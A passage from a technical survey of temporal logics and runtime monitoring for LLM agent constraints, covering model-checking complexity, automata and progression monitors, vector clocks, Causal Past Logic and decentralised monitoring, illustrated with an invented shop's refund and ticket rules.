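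| LTLf | PSPACE-complete: De Giacomo and Vardi | PSPACE-complete if runs end: Bansal and colleagues | Polynomial time: Markey and Schnoebelen | PSPACE-complete per verdict: follows from satisfiability |
| CTL | EXPTIME-complete: Fischer and Ladner, Emerson and Halpern | In P: Clarke and colleagues | – | – |
| CTL\* | 2EXPTIME-complete: Vardi and Stockmeyer, Emerson and Jutla | PSPACE-complete: Emerson and Lei | – | – |
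| Mu-calculus | EXPTIME-complete: Emerson and Jutla | In NP and co-NP: Emerson, Jutla and Sistla | – | – |
| ATL | EXPTIME-complete: Walther and colleagues | In P: Alur and colleagues | – | – |
| ATL\* | 2EXPTIME-complete: Schewe | 2EXPTIME-complete: Alur and colleagues | – | – |
| First-order temporal logic | Undecidable: Szałas | Undecidable if the data has no limit: follows from the halting problem | PSPACE-complete: Vardi | Polynomial memory for a fragment: Basin and colleagues |

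The dashes mark logics whose formulas describe a whole system, which a single trace does not settle in general.

### Labelling the states

Suppose that the shop's tickets go through five states, starting at *idle*:

| State | Atom true here | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| idle | none | idle, opened |
| opened | open | answering, escalated |
| answering | none | closed |
| escalated | none | escalated, closed |
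| closed | close | idle |

C3 for a single ticket is AG(open → AF close). Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's algorithm takes the subformulas from smallest to largest and labels the states where each one is true:

1. *Open* is true at *opened*, and *close* is true at *closed*.
2. For AF close, the algorithm labels *closed*, and then repeatedly labels any state whose next states all have the label. This adds *answering*. It never adds *escalated*, which can follow itself forever, or *opened*, which can lead to *escalated*.
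3. The implication open → AF close is therefore true everywhere except at *opened*.
4. For AG, the algorithm goes backwards along the transitions from *opened* and rules out every state that can reach it. All five can, so the whole formula is false everywhere.

C3 fails because a ticket that the agent passes to a human may stay there forever.

The algorithm handles each transition only once for each subformula, so its running time is proportional to the size of the graph times the number of subformulas. For AF, it stores the number of unlabelled next states for every state and lowers this count when one of those next states gets the label.

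The same idea works for ATL, except that a state gets the label if the coalition can choose moves that lead to labelled states whatever the other agents do. ATL\* is much harder to check because a strategy may have to depend on the entire history. When several agents each see only part of the state and remember what they saw, model checking is undecidable even for ATL, as Dima and Țiplea proved in 2011.

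### Searching for a violating run

For LTL, the usual method looks for a run that breaks the rule. Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Verification*, describe the general approach as a reduction to standard questions about automata, such as whether an automaton accepts anything at all. For C3, the steps are:

1. *Negate the formula.* The negation of G(open → F close) is F(open ∧ G ¬close), which describes the runs that leave a ticket open forever.
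2. *Translate the negation into a Büchi automaton.* Two states are enough. In *searching*, the automaton can read anything and stay where it is. When it reads a position with *open* and without *close*, it may also move to *pending*. It can stay in *pending* only while *close* is false, and *pending* is the accepting state.
3. *Combine the automaton with the system.* Each state of the combined graph is a pair, such as (idle, searching), and both parts move together.
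4. *Search for a reachable cycle that contains an accepting state.* The pair (escalated, pending) can follow itself, so such a cycle exists.

The run *idle, opened, escalated, escalated, …* therefore violates C3, and the program can show it to the engineer. If the search finds no cycle, every run satisfies the formula.

A specifier who trusts the humans to finish their work can check G F ¬escalated → G(open → F close) instead. This formula restricts only runs that are outside *escalated* infinitely often, and the system satisfies it. CTL cannot express the same assumption, so the checking algorithm has to change to include it.

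The automaton may need a state for every combination of subformulas, so its size can be exponential in the length of the formula. Building the whole combined graph could then take exponential memory, but the program can avoid this by generating pairs as needed and storing only a few at a time, which is why the problem is in PSPACE.

### Is CTL cheaper?

By these bounds, CTL looks much faster to check than LTL. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives the standard comparison. Both algorithms take time linear in the size of the system, but CTL checking is linear in the size of the formula, while LTL checking is exponential. A formula with 20 subformulas therefore contributes a factor of 20 for CTL and about a million for LTL.

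The factor of a million is a worst case, however, and C3's automaton has two states. The problem is also easier in theory for some restricted kinds of formula. *The Complexity of PLTL in Simple Cases* shows that it is only NP-complete for LTL formulas without nested temporal operators.

The bigger problem is the size of the system. Nobody writes out the combined graph of several agents working in parallel. An engineer describes each agent separately, and the combined graph has a state for every combination of their states. For k agents with ten states each:

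| Agents | States in the description | States in the combined graph | Bits to store one combined state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,000 | 12 |
| 6 | 60 | 1 million | 24 |
| 9 | 90 | 1 billion | 36 |
| 12 | 120 | 1 trillion | 48 |

At a microsecond per state, one pass over the graph takes about 17 minutes for nine agents and 11.6 days for twelve. For twelve agents, the labelling algorithm also needs 125 gigabytes to store one yes-or-no label per state.

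*An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 1999) gives an algorithm for CTL that works from the whole formula down to its parts and saves memory by never storing the full graph. Its memory use is linear in the length of the formula and grows as a power of the logarithm of the graph's size. Since the logarithm of 10ᵏ is proportional to k, the memory is polynomial in the length of the description.

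It saves only memory, and the running time can still be exponential in k. A much better algorithm is unlikely. Kozen (1977) showed that deciding whether several automata accept a common input is PSPACE-complete, and this problem can be expressed as checking EF p on components that move in step. CTL model checking is therefore PSPACE-complete for systems of parallel components, and so is LTL model checking.

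CTL takes less computation to check when the graph is small enough to write out and the formula is long. For a team of agents, the computation needed depends mainly on the number of combined states in both logics, so a specifier might as well choose the logic that can express the constraint. Model checking is harder for the mu-calculus in this case. Kupferman and colleagues proved that it is EXPTIME-complete for parallel components.

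They also showed that mu-calculus formulas can be checked on an explicit graph in linear time if no min and max equations depend on each other. C4 is an example, because its inner equation does not mention the outer variable X. For the full logic, Calude and colleagues (2017) found an algorithm that runs in only slightly more than polynomial time.

The model-checking algorithm for ATL takes time linear in the number of transitions, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of agents. If ten agents each choose between three moves at every state, each state has 59,049 combinations of moves.

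Engineers can often avoid the worst case. *From Quantified CTL to QBF* (2019) describes three families of methods as impressively successful. The first stores sets of states in compact diagrams that share common parts. The second uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for yes-or-no values that make a formula true, to check whether a violation exists within a given number of steps. The third skips redundant orderings of independent steps. None of these methods removes the worst case, and a search limited to 50 steps can miss a violation at step 51.

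### One bit for C1

A monitor checks only one run, and for C1 it stores very little. The rule has the form G α, where the only temporal operators in α are past-time ones. Havelund and Roşu's algorithm stores the value that each subformula of α had at the previous event, with "false" as the value before the run starts. At each new event, it computes the new values from the smallest subformula to the largest. It needs the previous value of φ to compute Y φ, and the previous value of φ S ψ to compute the new one.

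The monitor reports a violation when α is false. In C1, the only old value that matters is that of ¬logout S login, so one bit is enough:

valid := login ∨ (valid ∧ ¬logout)

The monitor reports a violation if the event is an access and *valid* is false. On the shop's log, the bit takes the values 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the monitor reports the access at position 4.

Accepting one-time codes as well adds a second bit, which a code sets to 1 and its expiry resets to 0. In another invented run, the agent reads the account twice after the user has logged out:

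| Event | Login bit | Code bit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| login | 1 | 0 | no violation |
| code | 1 | 1 | no violation |
| logout | 0 | 1 | no violation |
| access | 0 | 1 | no violation |
| expiry | 0 | 0 | no violation |
| access | 0 | 0 | **violation** |

The time to check each event depends on the length of the formula, not the length of the run. A manual of 1,000 rules with ten subformulas each needs at most 10,000 stored bits, or 1.25 kilobytes.

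The algorithm does not look ahead, so it could miss a violation that has become inevitable. This makes no difference for C1, because an agent can always comply by not reading any more accounts.

### When a short formula needs a huge automaton

Formulas that look forwards can be far more expensive to monitor. Suppose that an agent configures the refund system with n switches. It may test as many settings as it likes, and its last action is to deploy one of them. The deployed setting must be one that it tested:

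F(test ∧ (p₁ ↔ F(deploy ∧ p₁)) ∧ … ∧ (pₙ ↔ F(deploy ∧ pₙ)))

where pᵢ means that switch i is on. The formula requires some test in which every switch has the same position as in the deployment. Its length is proportional to n.

Just before the deployment, the monitor must have a record of which of the 2ⁿ settings the agent has tested. There are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of tested settings, and the monitor needs a different state for each, so five switches require over four billion states. Kupferman and Vardi (2001) proved in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* that safety formulas can also force this kind of doubly exponential growth.

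A monitor that stores its state as bits needs much less memory than the number of possible states suggests. It uses one bit for each combination of switch positions, so five switches need 32 bits and twenty need about 131 kilobytes. Listing all the states before the run starts, however, is infeasible.

A past-time formula would not help, because it would have to be exponentially long. Artale and colleagues proved this for a similar property.

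### Progression

A monitor can avoid building an automaton by using a satisfiability solver for each verdict. The events seen so far can be written as a formula, such as open ∧ X(login ∧ X access). If this formula and the rule cannot both be true, the rule is certain to be violated. If the formula and the negated rule cannot both be true, the rule is certain to hold. Each verdict therefore takes two satisfiability checks. Before the first event, checking whether a violation is certain is the same as checking whether the rule is unsatisfiable, so the monitoring problem is PSPACE-complete.

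The description grows with the run, though. ContrAgent avoids this by rewriting the rule itself after each event, a method called *progression*. Writing φ⁺ for what remains of φ after an event:

- An atom becomes "true" or "false".
- X φ becomes φ.
- G φ becomes φ⁺ ∧ G φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ⁺ ∨ (φ⁺ ∧ (φ U ψ)).

ContrAgent relies on a simplifier to detect contradictions. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) adds a satisfiability check at every event. The monitor first computes the value the formula would have if the run ended now. It then computes the remaining formula and checks whether any continuation could change that value.

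Take the two conflicting rules that the next action after a refund is a confirmation and that it is an entry in the accounts. After a refund, the remaining formula is

confirm ∧ entry ∧ G(refund → X confirm) ∧ G(refund → X entry)

If the solver's input also rules out actions that are both a confirmation and an entry, the solver finds that no continuation satisfies the specification. The monitor then reports a permanent violation at the refund, before the agent gets stuck.

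Progression can double the formula's length at each event, so in theory memory use can grow exponentially with the length of the run. With suitable simplification, however, the number of possible remaining formulas is finite and at most doubly exponential, like the number of states in the automaton. The formulas eventually repeat, so the monitor can reuse the solver's earlier answers. In effect, it builds only the part of the automaton that the run visits.

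Winkler and colleagues compared both methods on rules that a program had mined from records of real business processes. They joined all the rules for a process into one formula and monitored it on randomly chosen runs of the same process, with a limit of 180 seconds for each of the 3,637 pairs of formula and run. Lydia and Spot are two tools for building automata:

| Method | Pairs completed | Median time when completed |
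|---|---|---|
| Automaton from Lydia | 2,621 (72%) | 0.09 s |
| Automaton from Spot | 2,621 (72%) | 0.01 s |
| Progression | 3,535 (97%) | 0.19 s |
| Progression until the automaton is ready | 3,577 (98%) | 0.11 s |

When the automaton method ran out of time, it was almost always still building the automaton. Progression spent about 62% of its time on satisfiability checks. On a second benchmark, with formulas from a program synthesis competition, progression took about twice as long as the Spot automaton when both succeeded. Whenever only progression timed out, the final verdict was permanent. Progression probably timed out in these cases because the solver has to prove that no continuation exists.

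These tests somewhat understate the usefulness of automata for a shop that applies one manual to thousands of sessions, because the time limit included building the automaton. The shop could build it once overnight and use it for months. Progression suits manuals that change often or are too large to build an automaton for. It can also report which rule failed, which is difficult with a single automaton for the whole manual.

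Progression had a larger advantage on rules with arithmetic, where it completed 32 of 36 tests and the automaton method completed 19. No method can always succeed on such rules, but Winkler and colleagues proved that progression always finishes if the formula only compares variables with each other or with constants, and the variables range over the rational numbers. One rule that meets these conditions is that the refund total never falls and ends at $42 or less. After a refund of $50, the remaining formula requires the next total to be at least $50, so the solver can immediately report that compliance is impossible.

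### Data without a limit

A formula is *valid* if it is true of every possible run. For ordinary first-order logic, a program can list all valid formulas by generating every proof, as Gödel showed. Every valid formula eventually appears on the list, but we can't conclude that a formula is not valid because it hasn't appeared yet.

First-order temporal logic does not have even this much. Like formulas with arithmetic, its formulas can describe the run of any computer program, with one position of the trace for each step. Call this description *run*, and consider

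run → G ¬halt

The formula is valid exactly if the program never halts. If a procedure could list every valid formula, we could decide whether any program halts by running the program and the procedure side by side until either the program halts or its formula appears. Turing proved that no method can decide this for every program, so no such procedure exists.

The argument does not apply to ordinary first-order logic, which cannot express "after finitely many steps". Besides the intended models, its formulas allow models with moments that cannot be reached in finitely many steps, and the program might halt at one of those moments. In temporal logic, by contrast, G covers only positions 0, 1, 2 and so on.

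Hodkinson, Wolter and Zakharyaschev (2000) found large decidable classes among the *monodic* formulas, in which every subformula that starts with a temporal operator has at most one free variable. C3, written as G ∀t (open(t) → F close(t)), is monodic and uses only one variable, and satisfiability for such formulas is decidable. The ownership half of C2 is not monodic, because O record(x, u) has two free variables.

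Basin and colleagues' monitor can still check C2, because it evaluates the formula on tables that contain finitely many values, whereas validity concerns all possible runs with all possible data. The difficulty would return if the monitor also had to check how the run might continue, as in Gianola and colleagues' approach.

The monitor's memory use depends on the number of free variables, as well as on time limits and the rate of events. A table for a subformula with two variables could need a row for every pair of values, although O record(x, u) needs only one row per order if each order has one owner. Reading the same record again adds nothing to the table, so memory use depends less on the length of the run than on the number of different values in it.

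The freeze quantifier stores a value for later comparison. In *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, Demri and Lazić (2009) showed that satisfiability is decidable on finite traces if the formula uses only future operators and stores one value at a time. Satisfiability is undecidable on infinite traces even under these restrictions, and on finite traces if the formula can store two values or use past operators.

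Even in the decidable case, the bound on the running time grows faster than any *primitive recursive* function. These are the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start, and they include towers of exponentials of any fixed height.

C3 with a stored ticket number falls in the decidable case for sessions that end, but C2 doesn't, because it has to store both an order and its owner. This limit affects anyone who wants to test a manual for contradictions. Checking a finished log against either rule remains easy.

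### Replacing a rule during a run

A monitor that deletes logins after 30 minutes cannot switch to a limit of 60 during a run. Hublet and colleagues give a general test for whether such a change is possible, for past-time rules without data. A change is impossible exactly when two logs leave the old monitor with the same information but the new monitor would have to treat them differently.

Suppose the old rule requires a notification within 30 days of processing a user's data, and the new rule requires another notification within 30 days of each one. One log contains a single notification, on day 0, and the other contains none. Neither log contains any processing, so the old rule's monitor has stored nothing about either. On day 31, the first log violates the new rule and the second does not, but the monitor has no stored data to distinguish them.

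The way someone wrote the old rule can also matter. "The user once gave a password or once gave a code" and "the user once gave a password or a code" mean the same thing:

- O password ∨ O code
- O(password ∨ code)

Most monitors store information for each subformula. With the first version, they keep separate bits for the password and the code, so the shop can stop accepting codes in the middle of a run. With the second, they keep a single bit that doesn't show which one the user gave.

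For past-time LTL, deciding whether a change is possible is PSPACE-complete. Adding time limits in whole units, such as days, makes the problem EXPSPACE-complete. If timestamps can be any real numbers, it is still decidable, but it is complete for the class F_{ω^ω}, so its running time again outgrows every primitive recursive function.

The amount of computation depends on the length of the two rules, not the length of the log, and the shop does it once per change. The first two results also hold for monitors that do not store information for each subformula. With real-number timestamps, nobody knows whether the problem is still decidable for these monitors.

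A positive answer shows only that a conversion exists, because the general proof does not give an efficient way to compute the new monitor's state. The theory also does not yet cover rules with variables or future operators. A shop that may want to change C2 during a run therefore has to keep enough of the log to start the new monitor from the beginning.

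## How are constraints stated when agents act in parallel?

Every log so far has been a single sequence of events, and AgentLTL and ContrAgent also process events one after another. When the shop runs several agents at once, its software has to merge their activities into one sequence, and whether a constraint holds can depend on the order it happens to use.

An *interleaving* is a sequential order of all the agents' steps that keeps each agent's own steps in sequence. If two agents take ten steps each and never communicate, there are 184,756 interleavings, the number of ways to choose which ten of the twenty positions belong to the first agent. A *global state* records how many steps each agent has completed. Each agent can have completed 0 to 10 steps, so the interleavings pass through only 11 × 11 = 121 global states.

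| Agents with ten steps each | Interleavings | Global states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 184,756 | 121 |
| 3 | about 5.6 trillion | 1,331 |

The number of global states still grows exponentially with the number of agents, as it does in model checking, but it is much smaller than the number of orders.

An LTL formula is true or false of a single ordering of events. A specification for parallel agents must therefore define which orderings count, and whether the agents satisfy it should preferably not depend on the order in which the logging software recorded the events.

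### When another agent's step slips in

The formula G(refund → X confirm) means that a confirmation comes immediately after every refund. Suppose the paying agent refunds an order and then confirms it, but a second agent opens a ticket in between. The log is then *refund, open, confirm*. The formula is false because X refers to the next event in the whole log, even though the paying agent's own next action was to confirm.

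One remedy is to define "next" for each agent separately. If the atom *payer* marks the paying agent's events, the rule becomes

G((payer ∧ Y(¬payer S refund)) → confirm)

The part in front of the arrow is true when the paying agent acts and its own previous event was a refund. Other agents' events in between make no difference. (Unlike the original, this version passes if the session ends straight after the refund.)

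The other remedy is to do without X. Two sequences of states are *stuttering equivalent* if they differ only in how many times they repeat each state in a row. For example, repeating *abbccca* forever is equivalent to repeating *aaaabc* forever, since both reduce to *abcabc…* (Merz 2026, *Stuttering Equivalence and Stuttering Invariance*). An LTL formula without X has the same truth value on equivalent sequences. *Stutter-Invariant Temporal Properties Are Expressible Without the Next-Time Operator* (Peled and Wilke 1997) proves the converse: if an LTL property never distinguishes equivalent sequences, some formula without X expresses it. Giving up X therefore loses only properties that depend on how many times a state repeats. However, *A Note on a Question of Peled and Wilke Regarding Stutter-Invariant LTL* (2000) points out that Peled and Wilke's translation can make the formula exponentially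 larger.

This remedy works for atoms that describe states but can fail for atoms that describe events. Let *due* mean that a customer is waiting for a confirmation. When the second agent opens its ticket, *due* stays true, so the extra step only repeats a state. With atoms for events, the same step adds a position where neither *refund* nor *confirm* is true, so it is not a repetition. The formula refund U confirm then changes from true to false, even though it contains no X.

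### Fairness

An interleaving can also exclude an agent forever. Suppose one agent is about to close ticket T9 while another checks an inbox in an endless loop. In one possible interleaving, only the second agent ever acts, so T9 stays open and C3 fails. A model checker will report this run as a violation even though any reasonable scheduler would prevent it.

Fairness assumptions exclude such runs, and they come in two common strengths:

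- *Weak fairness*: an agent that is ready without interruption from some point on takes infinitely many steps, F G ready → G F step.
- *Strong fairness*: an agent that is ready infinitely often takes infinitely many steps, G F ready → G F step.

The difference between weak and strong fairness matters when agents share a lock. If the first agent can close T9 only while nobody has locked the ticket's record, and the second keeps locking and unlocking it, the first agent is never continuously able to close T9. Weak fairness therefore permits the run in which T9 stays open, but strong fairness excludes it. The formula to check is then "strong fairness → C3".

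Fairness guarantees that an agent gets turns but does not constrain what it does with them, so C3 still fails if the LLM uses every turn for something else. A monitor also cannot detect unfairness, because any finite prefix of a run can be extended to a fair run. A deadline works better in a running system.

### Simultaneous tool calls

Many LLMs can request several tool calls in a single turn, and the software may run them at the same time. The log can put these calls at one position or list them in an arbitrary order.

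Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, use the first encoding for a car that must warn about unfastened seat belts. Their formula requires that whenever the car has reached a certain speed, every occupied seat has its belt fastened. The formula relates readings from many sensors at one moment, so those readings have to share a position in the trace.

For C1, the encoding can change the verdict. Suppose that an agent's first turn requests a login and an account access together:

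| Encoding | G(access → (¬logout S login)) | G(access → Y(¬logout S login)) |
|---|---|---|
| Both at one position | true | false |
| Login listed first | true | true |
| Access listed first | false | false |

The first formula is the version of C1 used so far. It holds when the login and the account request share a position, because a login at the current position satisfies "since". But C1 is meant to stop the agent from requesting the account before it knows whether the login succeeded, which is what happened here. Adding Y fixes this by requiring an earlier login. Neither formula is reliable when the calls are put in an arbitrary order. If the software lists calls as they finish, for example, the verdict depends on which tool was faster.

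Some constraints make sense in only one encoding. "The agents never make two payments at the same moment" is true of every log that has one event per position, so it rules nothing out there. The τ²-bench rule against sending text and calling a tool in the same turn can be checked only on a log that records turns.

Tool calls may also take effect in a different order than the agent intended. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) calls this *tool-effect reordering* and shows it in ToolNode, the component that runs tool calls in the agent framework LangGraph. A sequencer that commits the effects in the order requested prevents this reordering.

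If the order of two calls is arbitrary, a cautious specifier can treat them as unordered and check whether the constraint holds in both orders. A monitor needs information about which events really are ordered to do this.

### Causal order and vector clocks

In 1978, Lamport defined an order on events that depends only on whether one event could have influenced another. One event *causally precedes* another if the same agent performed both in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events are *concurrent* if neither causally precedes the other.

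*Vector clocks* make this order easy to compute. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent, including itself, and adds 1 to its own counter at each of its events. Every message carries the sender's counters. When a message arrives, the recipient keeps the larger of the two values for each agent, then adds 1 to its own counter for the receipt. One event precedes another exactly when none of its counter values is larger than the other's and at least one is smaller.

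C5 allows a refund only if the latest fraud check known to the paying agent cleared that same order. In this invented run, a *checker* agent clears order B2 and later changes its verdict:

| Event | What happens | Clock (checker, payer) |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | checker clears B2 | (1, 0) |
| c2 | checker sends the clearance | (2, 0) |
| p1 | payer receives the clearance | (2, 1) |
| c3 | checker checks B2 again, and it fails | (3, 0) |
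| c4 | checker sends the failure | (4, 0) |
| p2 | payer refunds B2 | (2, 2) |
| p3 | payer receives the failure | (4, 3) |

The failed check, c3, has the larger first entry and the refund, p2, has the larger second one, so they are concurrent. The messages allow six orders of the seven events. The failed check comes before the refund in five of them and after it in one.

### Possibly and definitely

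A global state is *consistent* if every message received in it has also been sent. For the two silent agents, all 121 states are consistent. In the fraud-check run, 12 of the 20 possible states are consistent.

Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, gave two meanings to the claim that a condition φ held at some point in such a run:

- *Possibly φ*: at least one order consistent with the observed events passes through a global state where φ is true.
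- *Definitely φ*: every such order does.

"The latest check has failed and the payer has not yet paid" is possibly but not definitely true of the run, because in one order the refund comes first. "The payer has received a clearance and has not yet paid" is definitely true, because every order passes through a state where it holds, though the state may differ between orders.

These are EF and AF, applied to the graph of consistent global states. A single run of parallel agents therefore supports some branching-time claims. But the branches are only different orders of the events that occurred, so the run still can't establish C4.

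Cooper and Marzullo's algorithm collects the agents' local states centrally and builds the graph of global states level by level, where the states in each level include one more event than those in the level before. For "possibly", it searches for any state where φ is true. For "definitely", it continues only from states where φ is false, and if none are left before the end, every possible order of events passes through a state where φ is true. Ten agents with ten events each have about 26 billion global states if they exchange no messages, so in practice the method needs either few agents or frequent messages, which rule out many combinations of local states.

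### Global and local logics

A temporal logic can also treat all equivalent orderings of actions as one run. In the theory of *Mazurkiewicz traces*, a specifier declares which actions are independent. Two sequences are equivalent if swapping neighbouring independent actions turns one into the other. A Mazurkiewicz trace is the partial order that equivalent sequences share. If *a* and *b* are independent but both depend on *d*, then *abd* and *bad* belong to the same trace, but *adb* does not.

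Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, monitors such traces with this grammar:

φ ::= true | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | ⟨a⟩φ | φ U φ

A formula is true or false at a *configuration*, a finite set of events that includes every event preceding any of its members. ⟨a⟩φ means that an *a* can happen next and that φ is true after it. φ U ψ means that ψ is true at the current configuration or some later one, and that φ is true at every configuration in between, regardless of the order in which the events happen. If refunds and ticket openings are independent, ⟨refund⟩⟨open⟩φ and ⟨open⟩⟨refund⟩φ are equivalent.

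Leucker defines the verdicts "satisfied", "violated" and "undecided" as in LTL₃ and proves that equivalent prefixes always get the same verdict. Earlier tools instead took a property of single sequences and raised an alarm if *any* order equivalent to the observed one matched it. They can find bugs that did not appear in the observed order, but the specification still describes a single order.

Monitors for this global view can be far larger than ordinary LTL monitors, which are at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Walukiewicz showed in 1998 that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the size of the automaton for the trace logic, and the same holds for Leucker's monitor. A specifier could instead write an ordinary LTL formula, test whether it gives the same value to all equivalent orders, and build an ordinary monitor for it, but that formula may be longer than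 the trace-logic formula by an equally extreme factor.

*Local* logics evaluate formulas at one event, from the viewpoint of the agent that performed it. *Asynchronous wreath product and cascade decompositions for concurrent behaviours* (2021) shows that a local logic whose past operators refer to particular processes is as expressive as first-order logic over Mazurkiewicz traces. Diekert and Gastin had proved the same for the global logic, so the two logics are equally expressive over traces. Monitoring local formulas can take much less computation, because the monitor need not check combinations of agents' positions that no agent ever saw.

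### Causal Past Logic

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) adapts PT-DTL, a local logic from 2004, to LLM agents. The adapted logic is part of ZipperGen, a framework in which a programmer writes one workflow for several agents and the software derives each agent's part. Formulas in the logic serve as guards. One agent evaluates a formula, and the result determines which branch to take next or whether to repeat a loop.

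The grammar has terms t, atomic conditions α and formulas φ:

t ::= x | @A.x

α ::= p(t₁, …, tₙ)

φ ::= α | @A(φ) | Y φ | φ S φ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | ¬φ

The *latest visible event* of agent A, seen from an event e, is A's last event that causally precedes e, or e itself if A performed it. At an event e:

- x is the current agent's own value of the variable x.
- @A.x is the value of x at A's latest visible event.
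- @A(φ) is true if φ is true at A's latest visible event.
- Y and S have their usual meanings along the current agent's own events, ignoring everybody else's.

If no event of A is visible, @A(φ) is false, and so is any atomic condition that contains @A.x. Operators can be nested. @B(@A(φ)) concerns the latest event of A that was visible to B at B's latest visible event. That event of A may be older than the latest one the current agent has learned of directly.

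Suppose that the checker stores the order and the result of its latest check. At every event of the payer, C5 requires

refund → (@Checker.order = order ∧ @Checker.result = cleared)

At p2, the checker's latest visible event is c2, where the order is B2 and the result is "cleared", so the refund complies. After p3, the latest visible event is c4, and the formula forbids any further refund of B2.

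If *result* can also take on other values, such as "pending" when a new check starts or "filing" after it ends, the second condition can become

@Checker((result ≠ failed ∧ result ≠ pending) S result = cleared)

Bollig uses this form for a code-review workflow. One agent may merge a patch only if, as far as it knows, another agent's tests on that patch have passed and have not failed since. A security scan must meet a similar condition.

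Under this strict formalisation of C5, the payer can no longer refund B2 once it learns that the checker has since cleared order A1, because the latest check it knows of concerned a different order. To find the latest check *of B2*, the formula would have to carry the payer's order number back through the checker's history, which the logic cannot do without a freeze quantifier. Bollig's workaround for such cases is to use a separate reviewing agent for each item or a stored table with an entry for each. Having two checkers causes another problem, because their checks can be concurrent, in which case neither is "the latest".

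### The monitor and its overhead

Each agent runs its own monitor, which stores:

- a vector clock;
- for every agent, the truth value of each subformula at that agent's latest visible event;
- for every agent, the values of the variables that some formula reads remotely;
- its own variables, and the subformulas' values at its own previous event.

Every message carries the first three. When a message arrives, the monitor compares the message's clock with its own and copies the stored values for each agent about which the sender has newer information. It then counts the receipt, updates its own variables and evaluates the subformulas. At p1, for example, the payer copies the checker's entry with B2 and "cleared", and at p3 it replaces this with "failed". Messages that arrive out of order cannot overwrite newer values, because the monitor copies only values that are newer than its own.

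The correctness theorem guarantees that, immediately after an agent's monitor has processed any event of any run, the value it has computed for a formula is "true" exactly if the formula is true at that event. Bollig checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean, but the check does not cover the actual program's finite tables or memory bounds. The number of stored truth values is proportional to the number of agents times the number of subformulas. Only the clock's counters grow as the run gets longer.

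Bollig measured the monitor on an Intel laptop processor. The code-review guard has 16 subformulas, and the other rows come from artificial formulas:

| Agents | Atomic conditions | Remote variables | Time to process a receipt | Monitor data per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (code review) | – | 1 | 0.072 ms | 1.2 KB |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.154 ms | 1.1 KB |
| 32 | 16 | 4 | 0.557 ms | 17.0 KB |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.102 ms | 1.9 KB |
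| 8 | 64 | 4 | 0.764 ms | 14.1 KB |
| 8 | 128 | 128 | 2.903 ms | 58.0 KB |

The times exclude encoding and sending messages, but they are negligible next to an LLM call that takes seconds. The extra data could matter more if many agents exchange short messages.

In a small test of whether a coding agent can write such guards, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra wrote two workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions gave the right results. In one attempt, Codex first put the "since" outside the @ operator. The guard then looked back along the deciding agent's own events, so it could miss a failure that began and ended between two messages. Tests that Codex had written exposed the error.

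### Which verdict does C5 intend?

In the fraud-check run, the payer refunds B2 while the message about the failed check is still on its way. The payer's own monitor allows the refund, but a monitor that reads one time-sorted log for the whole shop would block it because the failed check comes first in that log.

C5 refers to the latest check "known to that agent", so the payer complied. This is a sensible standard for judging the agent, which could not act on a message it had not received, but it is too weak for a shop that wants to keep money from a fraudster. That shop needs a different constraint, "no refund of an order whose latest check failed". A guard that uses only the payer's knowledge cannot enforce this constraint, because p2 looks the same to the payer whether or not c3 has happened. To enforce it, the payer would have to ask the checker and wait for the answer, and the checker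 would have to leave its verdict unchanged until the refund was complete.

Conversely, the payer's guard can block a refund that would be allowed under the global log. This happens when the payer knows of a failed check but a later clearance is still in transit.

A check against the global log is only as reliable as the log's timestamps. If the checker's clock and the payer's clock disagree by more than the gap between the two events, the log may list the refund first even if it happened second, and the run would then pass the check. Based on the messages alone, the run possibly but not definitely violated the global constraint.

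### Monitoring without a central log

Bauer and Falcone wanted to reach the global verdict without a central collector, because a car's network has little capacity to spare for a constant stream of sensor readings. In their scheme, each component has a monitor that observes only that component's atomic propositions, and the monitors pass formulas to each other.

Each monitor uses progression, as ContrAgent does, but replaces any atom p that it can't observe with "p was true one step ago", which it leaves for another monitor to evaluate. It then sends the whole remaining formula to the monitor that can evaluate the most urgent of these past references, the one that reaches furthest back.

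Take F(a ∧ b ∧ c), where agents A, B and C each see only the atom with their own letter. The formula could mean that at some moment all three agents are idle, so that an update can start. At step 0, *a* and *b* are true and *c* is false:

- A's monitor is left with "*b* and *c* were true one step ago, or F(a ∧ b ∧ c)".
- B's monitor is left with the same formula, but with *a* in place of *b*.
- C's monitor knows that step 0 does not count and keeps the original formula.

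At step 1 all three atoms are true, but no monitor can detect this yet. B's monitor reports "satisfied" at step 3, after two more rounds of messages.

Bauer and Falcone proved that the monitors' verdicts are always correct and arrive at most n steps later than a central monitor's, where n is the number of components. On 1,000 random formulas with three components, the average delay was 0.3 to 0.6 steps. The monitors sent 24 to 28% as many messages as central collection would have needed, and about 8% as many for absence and existence patterns. However, each of their messages contains a formula, while a message in central collection contains a single event.

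The method assumes a synchronous bus, where all components step together and a message sent at one step arrives by the next. *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages* (2014) extends decentralised monitoring to regular languages and lets the monitors communicate at a different rate from the events. LLM agents don't fit a synchronous scheme well, because their steps can take anything from a second to several minutes. The delay is also a drawback for C5, because a global verdict that arrives two steps after the refund can't stop it. With Causal Past Logic, the payer gets an answer in time, but the answer covers only what the payer knows.

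### Between the check and the action

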